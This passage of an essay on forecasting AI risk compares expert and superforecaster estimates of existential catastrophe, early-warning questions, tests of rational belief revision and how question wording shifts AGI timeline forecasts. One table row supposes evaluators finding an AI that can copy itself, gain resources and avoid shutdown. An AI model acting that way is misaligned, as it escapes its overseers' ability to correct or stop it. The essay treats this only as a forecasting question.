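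The same pattern could arise without any difference in judgment, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose seven participants give AI extinction a 1% chance and three give it 10%, and each guesses that the group's median equals their own forecast. The median is 1%, so the seven are exactly right and the three are nine points too high. The participants who best predict the median then also give the lowest estimates of the risk, even though nobody has shown any insight into AI.

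*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this reading. It reports that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, and that their own forecasts were extreme at long range but not at short range. Karger and colleagues suggest a less favorable explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon.

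A person's surroundings may matter too. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Someone whose colleagues mostly worry about AI can reasonably guess that others do too. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

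One way to separate these readings is to score people on how well they predict each group's forecasts. A superforecaster who assumes that others agree with them will guess too low for the experts. One who understands the debate will put the experts near 3% and the superforecasters near 0.4%. Passing this test would show that a forecaster understands both sides, which is worth knowing, but it wouldn't show which side is right about AI.

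### Looking for early signs

The 22-person study looked for possible events by 2030 that would change each side's mind about 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then developed four for about an hour's work each. For every question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the forecast if it didn't.

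A question is useful only if there is a reasonable chance of a surprise and the surprise would have a large effect. At the start of the study, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
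| Respected AI safety researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The first question was one of the best for bringing the two sides together. If evaluators found such an AI, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group already half expected such a finding, so its members would become less worried if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

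A gap this wide can't close quickly if both sides are consistent. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone who expected to be persuaded would have to raise their forecast now.

The concerned group would change their forecasts most in response to progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics would respond to AI actually seeking power or to new technologies that could kill everyone. Six questions had answers that would not have changed the median person's forecast in either group, including one on whether US economic growth would average more than 4% a year. Each person's best question was typically 5% to 10% as useful as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

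Some of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions, which makes them awkward as early signs. Sceptics would learn most from seeing superforecasters change their minds, but most of the sceptics were themselves superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign that surprising new evidence had emerged. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the evidence may go unused for some time.

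Some dramatic results can settle little, as the question about mathematics shows. AI has since solved famous open problems, so this question will probably resolve Yes. That would count slightly in the sceptics' favour as forecasters, because they gave Yes a 20% chance, while the concerned group gave it 10%. But neither group said a Yes would change its view of the danger much.

Debate closed little of the gap either. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how governments and the public had responded to AI, not anything the sceptics had told them. Yet each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups were much closer on a broader question about a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity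 within a thousand years and the concerned group gave 40%, so much of their disagreement is about when the harm would happen.

The study did not measure what participants would think if several of these events happened together. Ten independent signs that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would leave about 60% of it, but signs of AI progress tend to arrive together, so their combined effect is hard to estimate.

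These forecasts will still be useful in 2030, because each participant has said in advance how particular results should change their mind. A sceptic who promised to move to 1% after a particular result but stays at 0.1% owes an explanation. Tetlock and colleagues call for such commitments, which they describe as reputational bets, because both sides in a long-running argument can otherwise explain away almost any result. Keeping such a promise shows that a forecaster is consistent and open to evidence, but not that the forecast is correct.

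### What revisions can reveal

The way forecasters revise their forecasts is also evidence of their reliability. Someone who expects to give an event a 60% chance next year should give it 60% today. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, so nobody should be able to predict whether a sound forecaster will raise or lower a forecast.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on this principle. It compares two quantities:

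Movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

Uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Here pₜ is the forecaster's probability at time t. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty over any period. The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The first bracket is already known at time t, and the second averages zero if today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's.

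Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecast is the chance that both land heads:

| Tosses | Forecast over time | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 |

The initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which exactly equals the average movement. Suppose someone's chance of human-level AI by 2035 goes from 40% to 60% and back, twice. The movement is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but the uncertainty hasn't fallen. Someone who often does this is probably overreacting to the news.

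The test doesn't need any question to resolve, so it is attractive for long-run AI forecasts, but it does need many revisions. Excess movement in a single forecast could be chance. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations suggest that, for a forecast that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, movement has to exceed about 1.3 to be suspicious at the 5% level. That would take 33 swings of 20 points, and few people have revised a forecast about human-level AI that often.

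The test works better across many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 events from the Good Judgment Project, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable habit. A platform could measure it on questions that resolve soon and account for it when the same person forecasts AI.

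The test can also miss forecasts that drift in one direction, which matters for AI. Suppose a forecaster moves from 10% to 100% in nine steps of ten points. The movement is 9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and the uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero, so the two match and the path passes. Yet if the forecaster did this on every question, anyone could predict the next revision after seeing a few. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at catching such drift. The simplest is to average the revisions, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, and check whether the average is close to zero over many questions and several separate periods.

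### Revised dates

Many people forecast AI by naming a year, which is harder to judge than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of revised averages is suspicious on its own, because whether a ten-year jump is large depends on how certain the forecaster was beforehand. A grader also needs to know how wide the forecaster's range was each time.

A forecast date can also move in the same direction year after year for good reasons. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the average wait is ten years. If a year passes without it, the average wait is still ten years, so the expected date moves a year later. Each year there is a 90% chance of this, and a 10% chance that the event happens and the date moves nine years earlier. The revisions average zero, although most of them go the same way. The forecaster's median date slips the same way, so a critic who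 complains that someone's date for human-level AI "keeps moving back" may be describing sound reasoning.

This can't explain a date that keeps moving earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects the published dates of several well-known forecasters. In 2023 and 2024 the dates mostly moved earlier. In 2025 everyone who changed their date, except Todd, moved it later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who changed theirs moved it earlier. Two reversals in four years are some evidence against a permanent bias. The long runs of revisions in the same direction could mean that the forecasters reacted too slowly, making several small changes when they should have made one large one. They could equally mean that the news kept surprising everyone in the same way. A few people who read the same news can't provide enough independent revisions to tell which explanation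 is right.

LEAP has better data, because it asks the same people again. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists spread their probability over the levels of a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average expected level for people who answered both times:

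| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are expected values, so the changes should average zero in the long run. A single upward revision doesn't violate this, because a sound forecaster should move up whenever the news is more impressive than they expected. Individuals also disagreed about the direction, with 15% moving up by more than one level and 11% moving down by more than one.

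The superforecasters' larger change is harder to interpret. It more than halved the gap between their forecasts and the experts', from 0.36 to 0.17. Perhaps the news surprised them more. But if a superforecaster could have guessed in 2025 that they would end up closer to the experts, their forecast should have been closer to begin with. A few more surveys would help settle this. If the superforecasters' forecasts rise again each time, it would make sense for an outsider to adjust the current one upward, but if they start to fall about as often as they rise, no correction is needed.

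The same survey also covered when AGI would arrive, but it has only one set of answers, so these dates can't show whether experts revised their forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happened. That year is easy to mistake for the expert's overall median, which is about 2057 because it includes the 20% chance that the panellists don't agree before 2100. The conditional forecast reaches 62.5% by then, and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

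Metaculus has run questions on the date of human-level AI since 2020. In 2022 and early 2023 the community's median dates moved more than a decade earlier. The median alone can't show whether the community had been biased towards late dates, because its membership was changing as AI became famous. Newcomers who expected human-level AI soon could have moved the median even if nobody had changed their mind. To judge the forecasters, Metaculus would need to follow the same people over time and track the probability they give to human-level AI arriving by a fixed deadline, such as 2035.

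### When the wording moves

Forecast revisions are informative only if the question means the same thing each time, which is hard to guarantee for AI. LEAP's write-up, for example, describes AGI in two ways. The main text describes a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The second sounds harder to achieve, so a panellist who had it in mind would give a later date.

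The main definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people use AI to get better at their jobs. But a panel vote resolves the question, and panellists may change their idea of what counts. If people expect more of "general intelligence" each time AI passes an old test, the date could keep moving later even if AI progresses as expected. The XPT question about Bostrom has the same weakness, with a single judge.

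Fixed criteria have the opposite problem. One Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car. AI could transform most office work without meeting that test, and forecasters who predicted the transformation would get no credit. Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. It adds that even a precise forecast can't be checked if nobody still collects the statistic it depends on.

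The answer options can also matter. LEAP asked panellists about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. Someone who expects less than that still has to choose "slow", so a rise in their expectations might not show up in their answers.

The answer format may have the largest effect of all on forecasts of rare events. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on the XPT announcement, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. Even a much smaller effect could matter, because the concerned group's 20% is only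 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

Survey organisers can measure the effect of new wording by asking the old and new versions in the same survey, with half the panel seeing each one first. Suppose the old version gave a median of 2052 last year, and this year it gives 2045 while a new, stricter version gives 2050. Comparing last year's 2052 with this year's 2050 would suggest that forecasts moved only two years earlier, when they moved seven years earlier on the same question and the stricter wording added five years to the median.
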